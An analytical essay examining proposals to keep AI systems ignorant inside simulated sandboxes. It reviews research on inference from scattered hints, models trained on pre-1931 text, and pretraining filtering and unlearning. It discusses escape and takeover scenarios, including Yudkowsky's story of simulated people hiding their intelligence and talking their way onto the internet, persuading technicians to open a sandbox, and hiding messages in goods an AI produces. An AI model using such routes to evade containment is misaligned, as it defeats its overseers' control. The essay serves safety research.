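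Computer security is closer to Go, because a program runs or crashes, an attack gets in or fails, and the result is often clear within seconds. An agent with a computer to practise on might therefore learn to break software without reading about it, and perhaps without even knowing that it is dealing with software. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents from scratch to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. After hundreds of millions of rounds, the seekers had learned to exploit an oversight in the simulation's rules of movement that let them ride across the arena on top of boxes. They found the exploit by trial and error, without knowing what a simulator is, though it had no effect outside the game.

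### Learning from experience outside games

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), predict that AI will learn mainly from its own experience. They argue that developers have nearly used up the best human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that a system cannot discover what people don't know by imitating them. They expect future agents to act in the world over long periods and learn from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or a student's exam marks.

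In one of their examples, an agent that learned to reason from the thoughts of people five thousand years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one that learned from people three hundred years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to move from one way of thinking to the next. The example is relevant to the village because it supports Cannell's view that a primitive culture limits the minds that grow up in it. It also means that an agent able to experiment can get past that limit, at least as far as its world allows.

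The leading example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, started from human knowledge. It first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

The 2025 results that sound most like learning without human data also started with models trained on human text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero had learned to reason by trial and error, without worked examples from people. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. But its base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. In May 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues published *Absolute Zero*, in which one model invents programming puzzles, solves them, and learns from a program that checks its answers. The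 "zero" refers only to the data for this stage, which began with an existing language model pretrained on human text.

Dreamer, an AI agent built by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, started without human text or recordings of human play. A 2025 paper in *Nature* describes how it learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a long task that involves gathering wood, making tools and mining iron. Human knowledge still came in through the reward, because the agent earned a point for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, and people who knew how to get one had chosen those milestones.

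In these examples, the systems that start without human text master games and simulated worlds with clear rewards, while the systems that reason across mathematics and programming start from human text. This fits Cannell's view, but it is weak evidence that broad ability cannot develop from experience alone. Human text is easy to obtain and works well, so developers have had little reason to test how far they could get without it.

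### Facts, methods and practised skill

"Knowledge" in this argument covers facts, such as that uranium exists or that computers run programs; methods of thought, such as algebra or the controlled experiment; and practised skills, such as sewing a waterproof boot or persuading a reluctant person. An agent can have one of these without the others. The Polar Inuit knew about kayaks but lacked the skill to build them, and AlphaGo Zero was extremely skilled at Go but knew almost no facts.

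Methods of thought are partly inherited too. Henrich and Muthukrishna list fractions, number systems and standards of evidence, such as whether a dream is a reason to believe something, among the "thinking tools" that people get from their culture. A genius in 400 BCE would lack many of the tools that modern scientists learn at school, and so would discover new facts more slowly.

However, Cannell cannot keep his agents short of methods and skill, because he wants to test them for both. He would give the simbox a system of magic, a difficult puzzle that stands in for technology, to see how well the agents innovate. They would also have to cooperate and compete with one another to survive. An agent that succeeded could be good at experimenting, planning patiently and lying. But it would lack facts about the outside world. It would not know that a computer is running its world, that people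 are watching, or that those people have a network.

The village argument therefore depends only on the AI lacking facts. Premise 2 makes the broader claim that a mind without inherited knowledge can do little. This is roughly true of a lone person in the Arctic, but false of AlphaGo Zero at Go. It would also poorly describe any agent that Cannell thought worth testing.

An agent's ignorance of facts is weak protection, because facts are much quicker to pass on than skills. Someone can tell an agent in one sentence that it is a program and that a person is reading its words. Breaking into a network or growing a pathogen would still take long practice with things the agent has never handled. Persuading people might not take that practice if the agent has spent a lifetime persuading simulated neighbours whose minds resemble ours.

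## What a system kept ignorant could work out

Premise 2 assumes that an agent could not work out that it is a program if nobody told it. The best-known argument for the opposite view is *That Alien Message*, a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published in 2008.

### A message in the stars

The people in the story have an average IQ of 140, and one in every thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one star each second, and each change makes a star exactly 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People treat the changes as the 1s and 0s of a message, which stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

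The analysts start by looking for repetition. The bits fall into groups of 32, and the sequence roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, so they arrange the groups in a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. Some think the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Others think it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. To weed out theories that merely fit the data, researchers show students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It shows slight movements that fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading automata. By the fifth grid, people can predict almost everything they see.

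Eventually they conclude that they live in a simulation and that the senders are not very bright. They hide their intelligence, wait until the senders give them a way to reply, talk the senders into providing internet access, and take over. Between the first conversation and the takeover, three days pass for the senders and half a billion years for the people inside.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that there are limits, but thinks they lie far above anything people achieve. On average, one more bit cannot rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A repetitive message holds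 no more information than a compressed copy of it, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about that quantity.

Even if he is right, the story is weak evidence about a human-level AI in a simbox. Its people know nothing of the outside world, but they know mathematics, computing and evolutionary theory, so they are more like a sealed system that has been taught these subjects than like a villager from 1000 BC. They also have a whole civilisation's brainpower and ten years to study each picture. The senders are trying to teach them something, whereas the builders in Cannell's proposal would send no messages. Cannell writes in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* that information would generally flow only out of the simulation.

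### What a picture leaves out

In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, published a long reply to the claim about the apple, granting that the first few frames would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks in the middle of the red patch move further than marks near its edge, and some vanish on one side while others appear on the opposite side. A good reasoner could infer from this that a solid object is turning in three dimensions. A third frame might suggest acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, and frame 21 shows little that the first 20 did not. Extra detail does not help if it is irrelevant. For example, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on records hardly more useful information than a toy camera would.

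Newton's law of gravity, for example, is very hard to work out from such a film. Under the law, every mass attracts every other, yet two falling apples do not visibly move together. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. The film therefore counts against Newton's law, unless the viewer guesses that something about 10^25 times as massive as an apple is out of shot. It would be simpler to explain the fall by supposing that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

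titotal then admits that the pictures of an apple and of grass that illustrate the post are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. This is the part of the reply that matters most for a simbox, whose agents could discover only its own physics. Builders who want to save computing time will choose the simplest laws that serve their purpose, and those may have little in common with ours.

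Yudkowsky's claim is still partly defensible, because he wrote only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, while titotal takes him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. Some readers defend Yudkowsky by arguing that few rival theories are as compact, but others answer that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is easier to program. For a sandbox, it is more useful to ask, as titotal does, whether the agent could achieve anything with what it had inferred. An agent with a thousand theories of the outside world and no way to choose among them cannot base a plan on any of them.

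### Counting the bits

Suppose an agent has thought of 2^30, or about a billion, equally likely hypotheses about who built the camera it sees through. Each bit of relevant evidence halves the number, so after 30 bits one hypothesis is left. In general, it takes *k* bits to single out one of 2^*k* equally likely possibilities. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, holds 24 million bits, 800,000 times as many as the agent needs.

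Few of those bits are relevant, though. An observation gives log2(*p*/*q*) bits of evidence for one account over another, where *p* and *q* are its probabilities under the two accounts. If the apple would look equally red whoever built the camera, then *p* = *q*, and its redness gives log2(1) = 0 bits of evidence about who built it.

Faint traces can still add up, as Yudkowsky says. Imagine that with one design of sensor the last digit of each dot's brightness is a 1 in 51 percent of cases, and with another design in 50 percent. If the first design is the real one, each dot provides on average

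0.51 × log2(0.51/0.50) + 0.49 × log2(0.49/0.50) ≈ 0.00029 bits

in its favour. About 104,000 dots would then provide 30 bits, and the picture has a million. But the sum works only if the dots vary independently, and only if the agent has both designs in mind. An agent that has never conceived of an electronic sensor might notice the surplus of 1s and have no reason to connect it with a maker.

Moderately inefficient reasoning slows an agent down less than one might expect. If a perfect reasoner rules out half of the remaining accounts at each step and needs 30 steps, an agent that rules out only a quarter at each step needs about 72.

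The computing needed can grow much faster than the evidence needed. To test an account, the agent has to work out what that account predicts. If this takes one second per account, going through 2^30 accounts takes 34 years. With 2^60 accounts, the agent needs only twice as much evidence, but the computing takes more than 36 billion years, or 36,000 years on a million machines. Yudkowsky's standard of perfect inference, Solomonoff induction, means considering every hypothesis a computer could run and giving more weight to the simpler ones. He describes it as a theoretical limit, and reaching it would take infinite computing power.

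Real investigators avoid most of this work by solving a problem in parts. The analysts in the story found the width of the grid first, then the number of dimensions, then the laws of motion, and they could check each answer before going on. If a 60-bit answer splits into six 10-bit parts that can be checked separately, the agent has only 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 possibilities to try, which takes less than two hours at one second each. Cavendish's cage likewise let him test gravity separately from the wind. An agent in a simbox could experiment on its simulated world in this way, but it could experiment on the machine running that world only if its actions inside changed the machine's behavior in a way it could see.

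### Hints scattered through training

A language model has much better evidence about the real world because its training text describes that world in many different ways. Removing a dangerous fact from the text may leave hints behind. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could put such hints together.

Researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements about the position of "City 50337", such as that it lies 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. No statement named the city, which was Paris. The training also covered four other hidden cities. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, and they slightly altered the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it the statements again or letting it reason in writing. Ten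 models trained this way answered such questions correctly 56 percent of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57 percent.

In another test, models learned from examples that each showed a single coin flip. Answers from 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly indicated whether the model's coin came up heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Telling those two coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined many examples. In a third test, models assigned an average probability of 80 percent to the correct values of hidden variables that could each be only 0 or 1. Models did worse when what they had to infer had no name. When the examples came from two unlabelled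 arithmetic functions, the models identified the pair more often than chance, but not reliably.

Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this where safety was at stake, because the inferences would be much more complex. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared them on, and models have improved a great deal since, so their view is much less reassuring now. The result on cities does not contradict Cannell, because the models already knew Paris, where it is and what people eat there, and only had to connect a new label with it. Picking one city out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, which a few rough distances can supply. A model that had never encountered the idea of a city would have had to invent it. Censoring one fact is therefore weak protection if related facts remain, and leaving out the whole subject protects much better.

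Later work extends the finding to what models learn about themselves. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that a model can infer the behaviour its developers are training it to show and describe it when asked. It also cites evidence that models learn more from sources that their other training data supports than from sources it contradicts. If so, planting a false history to mislead an AI may work less well than leaving the subject out.

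Longer chains of inference are harder. To say who taught A's father, a model has to combine the facts that B is A's father and that C taught B. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to do this without writing down the middle step, but only with a great deal of training data. A model that reasons in writing can write down the middle step instead, but then the people watching can read it too.

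### Models trained only on old text

A few groups have built language models that lack whole subjects, by training them only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion word fragments of English from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments*, an overview from September 2026, still counts it among the largest of its kind.

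Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie could learn to program, although its training texts predate the digital computer. They gave it some short Python programs as examples and 100 attempts at each new problem. All its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, it was given a function that disguises a text by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the function that restores the text. Models of this kind slowly improve at the test as they get larger, but they remain far behind models trained on text from the web.

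Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest testing for other discoveries and inventions, such as the helicopter, photocopying and Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. So far they have reported results only for the Python problems.

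Talkie is also poor at predicting history. Levine and colleagues measured how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable, especially those of events in the 1950s and 1960s. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

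A new word may not help such a model much. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese language model that explained the internet in terms of manufacturing quotas under the Qing dynasty, artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma, and Bitcoin through ancient jade rituals. The explanations were completely wrong, though their grammar was faultless. Telling an agent that it is a program may likewise achieve little if the agent knows nothing that resembles a program.

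These models are far below human level, so their failures are weak evidence about what a human-level AI could derive. Talkie answered 56 percent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while a modern model with fewer than a third as many weights answered 77 percent correctly. Some of Talkie's weakness comes from badly scanned books. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on raw machine transcriptions achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. At least one human, Albert Einstein, did get from the physics of 1911 to general relativity in four years.

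Keeping later text out has also proved difficult, which makes any apparent discovery hard to trust. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text with a program that looked for anachronisms, but an earlier and smaller version still correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of the laws he signed. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

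Luo, Shinnick and colleagues took more care in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained their model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion word fragments dated between 1700 and 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. To check for leaks, they collected 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia and kept the 1,744 that a modern model could describe and date correctly. They then asked TypewriterLM and four other models trained on old text about these events, and used the modern model to grade the answers. The table gives the share of events for which each model gave correct information beyond what the question contained.

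| Model | Weights (billions) | Text up to | Events before that date | Events after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

When answers also had to give the correct year, no model got more than 0.1 percent of the later events right. The scores are low partly because the models recall facts poorly. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leaked knowledge, but it also recalled almost nothing about its own period. Talkie scored zero on later events under the stricter marking, although its makers had found that it had some knowledge of the United Nations. So although the test can detect leaked knowledge, a score of zero doesn't prove there is none.

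Two of the leaks in TypewriterLM concerned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced them to library catalogues that list some journals under the year they began, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 passed the filter. GPT-1900 has had a similar problem. Its maker, Michael Hla, notes in the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard version includes some text from after 1900, and he has trained a cleaner version for physics. If the standard version rediscovered some twentieth-century physics, nobody could be sure that it had not read about it.

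Adapting a modern model to the past works less well than pretraining one on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that modern models did not write convincingly as people of the past when asked to, and that readers could still spot the difference after the models had trained further on old text. It concludes that only pretraining on old text guarantees that a model will avoid anachronism, but the catalogue problem shows that even this guarantee depends on the texts being dated correctly.

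### Whether an agent could tell that it is simulated

Cannell expects that the agents in a simbox would never realise their world is simulated, and would probably lack "even the precursor concepts" for the idea.

Judging by human history, those concepts come early. In the fourth century BCE, Plato wrote about a divine craftsman who made the world, and about prisoners in a cave who mistook shadows for real things. Many peoples have believed that unseen beings watch and judge them. An agent with the culture of an ancient village could suspect that somebody had made its world and was watching it, even if it had no idea what a computer was.

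An agent needs much less evidence to suspect that its world is artificial than to plan an escape. If it starts out giving a one-in-a-million chance that its world is artificial, 20 bits of evidence are enough to bring it to even odds. To get out, it would need to know what kind of machine runs the world, where the software has a flaw, or what the world's makers want. Those facts take many more bits to learn, and few of them would be visible from inside. An agent can also find a flaw by accident, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did, but their exploit worked only inside the game.

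The builders' shortcuts are likely to give an agent evidence that its world is artificial. Cannell suggests faking large populations, for example. He also prefers to keep copies of one mind in separate worlds, since a hundred fast-learning copies together could make a world less believable. Above all, he wants to steer agents into situations that test their altruism, ending with a choice between saving everyone else and keeping power for themselves. An agent that kept facing such dilemmas might reasonably suspect that someone was arranging them.

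A world that nobody had arranged would contain fewer clues. In one online discussion of the idea, a participant proposed starting a vast Game of Life, a cellular automaton, from a random pattern and waiting for intelligent beings to evolve in it and build an AI. That AI could not tell whether it was in a simulation or in a universe that really worked by those rules. Another participant replied that some other AI would arrive before anyone had enough computing power for this. Putting a ready-made neural network into the world would take far less computing power, but the network itself would be evidence of a maker, because nothing in its world could have produced it.

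Whether an agent could read that evidence depends on how well it can examine itself. People cannot perceive their own neurons by introspection, and Aristotle believed that the brain cooled the blood. A simulated agent would have the same difficulty unless it could study others of its kind from the outside. If it opened a dead agent's skull and found nothing there that could think, it would have a clue that its own thinking happened somewhere else.

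Systems trained on text carry clearer marks of their makers, even when the makers have tried to avoid them. Luo and colleagues note that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes produces the words "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues had one of Anthropic's Claude models grade talkie's answers to improve its conversation, and after this training a smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. A capable system in either model's position could infer that someone from a later period had processed its training texts or shaped how it writes.

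In Yudkowsky's story, the people who worked out the truth could hide their discovery because the senders saw only what those people chose to signal. If an agent's thoughts are as easy to read as Cannell expects, his builders could stop a simulation when the agent first suspected the truth, long before it had a plan.

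## Whether human knowledge can be kept out of a useful system

Premise 3 is that builders can withhold human knowledge from a system and still have something worth testing. The most capable systems of 2026 got most of their ability by learning from public text, so they already contain human knowledge before anyone builds a sandbox. Disconnecting them from the internet does not remove what they have learned.

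Jermyn predicted this difficulty in 2022. Cannell set it aside because he expected a language model to be only one module of a general system, and he thought that training only that module on the internet was not dangerous in itself. He worried more about several projects that were building agents to operate virtual computers with full web access. He thought people might be in trouble if those projects reached general intelligence before agents raised in games and simulations did.

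Cannell was right that making a text predictor bigger would not be enough. Developers have since added long stages of training by trial and error, and have given models tools. But they built both on the language model, so the same model that learned from text also makes the plans and writes the code. A laboratory therefore cannot test the system without its language module, because very little would remain. So far, the kind of agent Cannell worried about is ahead of the kind he hoped for.

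### Filtering the training text

Developers can try to keep a subject out of a language model by filtering it from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on biology that could help someone make a weapon, using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for the dangerous ones. They were concerned about models that anyone can download and alter, so they wanted the ignorance to survive tampering.

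O'Brien and colleagues first had another language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for those terms and flagged any that contained at least two. For the main stage of training, they dropped every flagged document, 8.4 percent of the total. For a shorter final stage, they compared two filters. The strict one again dropped everything flagged, this time 9.4 percent. The milder one passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, trained on labelled examples to recognise the dangerous material, and dropped only the 5 percent that the classifier rejected. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

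O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion word fragments. On the harder version of the test, where a model must judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on 305 million word fragments about the missing subject. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood.

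O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good text on the subject, because the documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce.

The filtered models also did well on a test of 1,000 questions when the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them. So if the builders of a sandbox rely on filtering, they must also control everything that the testers show the system, because a single document could supply what the filter removed.

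Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The share of correct answers on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. The filter removed (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25), or a third, of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on tests of general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The researchers had to train a model to discover that adding one classifier to the filter did not help. That classifier had been the best at recognising dangerous documents written for the purpose, but the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data.

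Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only very specific information had made little difference, and he thought that removing enough to matter would probably take out a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He also expected filtering to become less useful as models look things up for themselves. A researcher who had published on filtering replied that Wei had not said how thorough the filters were, or whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. The complaint is fair, because replacing documents had helped models keep their general knowledge of biology in public experiments. But outsiders have little other evidence about filtering in large commercial models. Fortune's *Worried AI could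 teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's colleagues, as calling the companies "incredibly secretive" about such work. OpenAI, however, has said that it filtered biosecurity knowledge out of a model it released for download.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, weakened a model's knowledge of a subject much more by removing words and phrases from the training text than by removing whole documents. A document filter misses facts mentioned in passing in texts on other subjects, and models can learn from very little. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases on English pages. Rathi and Radford removed medicine and tried to keep biology. With the word-level filter, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with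 one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The word-level filter slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on less related subjects.

In these experiments, filtering worked better as the models got larger. The trend may not continue, because a larger model can learn more from what the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering will need to become broader as models grow.

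### Removing knowledge from a trained model

A developer could also train a model on everything and then try to remove the unwanted knowledge, which is called unlearning. RMU, one of the best-known methods, trains the finished model a little further so that its internal activity turns to noise when it processes text on the unwanted subject and stays the same on other text. Knowledge removed this way is easy to restore. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, with no dangerous biology in them, quickly undid the effect of a similar method called circuit breaking.

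Unlike filtering, circuit breaking prevented models from using dangerous facts even when the prompt contained them. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined further training with facts in the prompt, none of the defences worked, alone or together. They also tried mixing false biology into the training text and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Their filtered models often scored higher on the test of dangerous knowledge after training on the false texts, perhaps because they had learned to guess better.

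Because text is hard to label correctly, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prepare for the removal before training starts. They report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but that only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Their method reserves a small part of the network, about 1.5 to 3 percent of the components in each layer, for the subject to be removed. Training on text labelled as that subject adjusts only the reserved part. On some of the other text, the program switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text without a clear label can adjust the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

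Removal can still work when some of the text on a subject is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million word fragments, unlabelled. After the removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 fragments, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved part of the model begins to specialise in Spanish, it stores most of what the model learns from further Spanish text, labelled or not.

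Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The method needed 5 to 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general ability. Recovering the lost biology took 92 million word fragments of further training, compared with 13 million after RMU. They describe the work as a proof of concept because their models are far smaller than commercial ones. A single run also produces two versions of a model, one with the subject and one without, so a laboratory could study the one without before letting anyone use the other.

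*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a related idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of their many sub-networks, called "experts". The developer gathers hazardous knowledge into certain experts and deletes them. Some of that knowledge remains in the rest of the network, so the developer then does a light round of unlearning. The model also loses some other knowledge, mostly of neighbouring subjects.

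*DETER* (November 2026) combines filtering with suppression. While the model learns from the filtered text, it is also trained to be worse at predicting medical text. The largest model has just over a billion weights. The table compares how much text on the removed subject was needed to undo the removal in these experiments. In the last three rows, "recovered" means that the model predicted such text as well as a model from which the subject was never removed.

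| Method | Subject removed | Weights | Later training on that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Still resistant after 305 million word fragments |
| Reserved part of the network (Shilov and colleagues) | Biology | 254 million | Recovered after 92 million |
| Filtering alone (*DETER*) | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Recovered after 0.1 million |
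| Filtering and suppression (*DETER*) | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Recovered after 2.1 million |

The numbers vary so much that nobody can yet say in general how long a model's ignorance would last. The experiments differ in subject, training text and method of attack, and O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to test questions, not prediction. The best result in *DETER* corresponds to about 1.6 million words, or sixteen books of 100,000 words each. If someone gave books to a system as capable as a skilled person, it might need fewer than sixteen.

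### Computers, people and the present

These experiments removed a branch of biology or medicine. Cannell's claim requires an agent that knows nothing about computers, the people watching it, or the modern world. People write far more about these subjects than about one branch of biology or medicine.

The biology that Shilov and colleagues removed made up 3.7 percent of their Wikipedia text. Wikipedia's classification service sorts articles into four broad groups: culture, geography, history and society, and science and technology. A filter for people would have to remove nearly all of the culture and the history and society articles, and much of geography. A filter for computers would then remove part of science and technology. The keyword search that worked for O'Brien and colleagues would also fail, because words such as "she", "asked" and "Tuesday" reveal something about people and appear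 on almost every page, whereas a word like "pathogen" is rare outside its subject. Web pages on any subject also often contain menus, links and dates, which reveal something about computers and the present.

Developers today filter training data much more narrowly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the makers of a recent language model removed duplicates, sexually explicit material and personal information. Removing personal information protects individuals, but it leaves in what the text contains about how people think, what they want and how others have deceived them.

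Filtering may also be poorly suited to preventing manipulation. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a fact about a virus, from propensities, such as a tendency to produce insults or go along with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works on knowledge because a precise fact appears in only a few documents. Propensities don't depend on precise facts, and earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick. Persuading a technician to open a sandbox requires a working understanding of people, which a model can learn from almost any novel or email.

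Researchers have begun trying other ways to remove unwanted behaviours. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a detachable add-on absorbs the behaviour during later training, and the developer then removes the add-on. The paper's largest models had 8 billion weights in trial-and-error training, slightly more than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and 32 billion in training on examples. This method would make an agent better behaved but not more ignorant, because a model that no longer manipulates people may still know how to.

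Some of the knowledge that would help a model escape a sandbox is easier to filter out than the rest. A filter could remove a list of known flaws in a particular operating system much as it removes virology. The ability to find new flaws is harder to separate, because it draws on the same understanding of programs that a model needs to write and repair them. A developer who kept a model from learning about software at all would have to give up using it for programming, which is one of the main uses of current models. Labelling the data is also tricky. Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on the words around it.

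Some researchers have proposed removing only writing about AI safety. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving out papers that describe how an AI could scheme, deceive or sabotage. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on measuring how much discussion of AI control and evaluation the popular training datasets contain, with the aim of training models without it. Wei, despite his doubts about filtering biology, did not rule out filtering safety papers, since they have few other uses. A model trained this way would learn less about how laboratories watch and test their systems. It would still learn what a laboratory is and how to write a program, so it would be far less ignorant than the AI Cannell has in mind. It could also infer some of the missing material, as the models that identified Paris from distances did.

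A heavily filtered model might notice that something was missing. The most effective version of Rathi and Radford's method replaces each removed word with a marker, and text full of these blanks is evidence that somebody has edited it. Rathi and Radford could also tell from a filtered model's internal activity whether it was processing medical words, almost as reliably as with an unfiltered model. That doesn't prove that the model draws any conclusion from the difference between medical words and others. But when they trained a filtered model to refuse medical questions, it refused twice as often as an unfiltered one, so it could make some use of the distinction between what it had learned and what it hadn't.

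If a filter did manage to remove all knowledge of computers, people and the present, the resulting model might still do mathematics, physics and much of chemistry, describe plants and rocks, and play board games. It could not write software, teach, practise law or run a business, and it would fail as a doctor because it would not understand a frightened patient. So much skilled work involves people or computers that a language model without knowledge of either would probably not count as human-level, however safe it was.

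Cannell's simulated agents avoid this problem because they learn about minds, language and society from one another. This also means they can develop social skills even though his scheme withholds facts about the real world.

### Selling games and art

Nathan Helm-Burger, who writes about AI safety online, proposed training a general AI on data with no information about humans or computers and keeping it in a sandbox. The AI would pay for itself by making digital goods such as games and art, which people would check for dangerous content before selling. Meanwhile, alignment researchers could study the system safely. Its operators could wipe its memory at any time, limit its intelligence and speed, and prevent it from modifying itself.

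Helm-Burger admits that this would earn less than an AI that knows about people and works on the internet. The safety researchers he first spoke to told him that the plan might gain a little time but would not work for extremely superhuman systems, which would see through the simulation, break out of any sandbox and hide dangerous content in the goods. He replied that studying the system might speed up alignment research enough for the extra time to matter, but they still thought the plan too risky. A few months later, he says, worried researchers had come to accept the idea of developing AI in a sandboxed simulation, because it seemed reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

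The objection about superhuman systems does not count against the claim about human-level AI, but it does show that the goods an AI produces are a channel out of the sandbox. A landscape or a set of board game rules leaves less room for a hidden message than an essay addressed to the reader, but a large file could still contain one.

Another reader asked how a system could make goods that people wanted if it had never heard of people, and whether it could deduce the existence of humans and computers from the rest of its data. Helm-Burger answered the first question by naming goods that need little knowledge of people, such as detailed three-dimensional landscapes with complex ecosystems of plants and animals, and new strategy games that AI agents develop by playing one another. For work such as medical research, he would use narrow systems that do not act as agents.

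His examples are partly plausible. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can become extremely good at a game without human examples, and agents that play a new game many times could find out whether one side has an unfair advantage, but not whether people would enjoy it. The keepers could judge that themselves and sell only the best of many games. But if they used sales or reviews to train the system, they would be teaching it about human taste, and it would learn more about the customers as the business became more successful.

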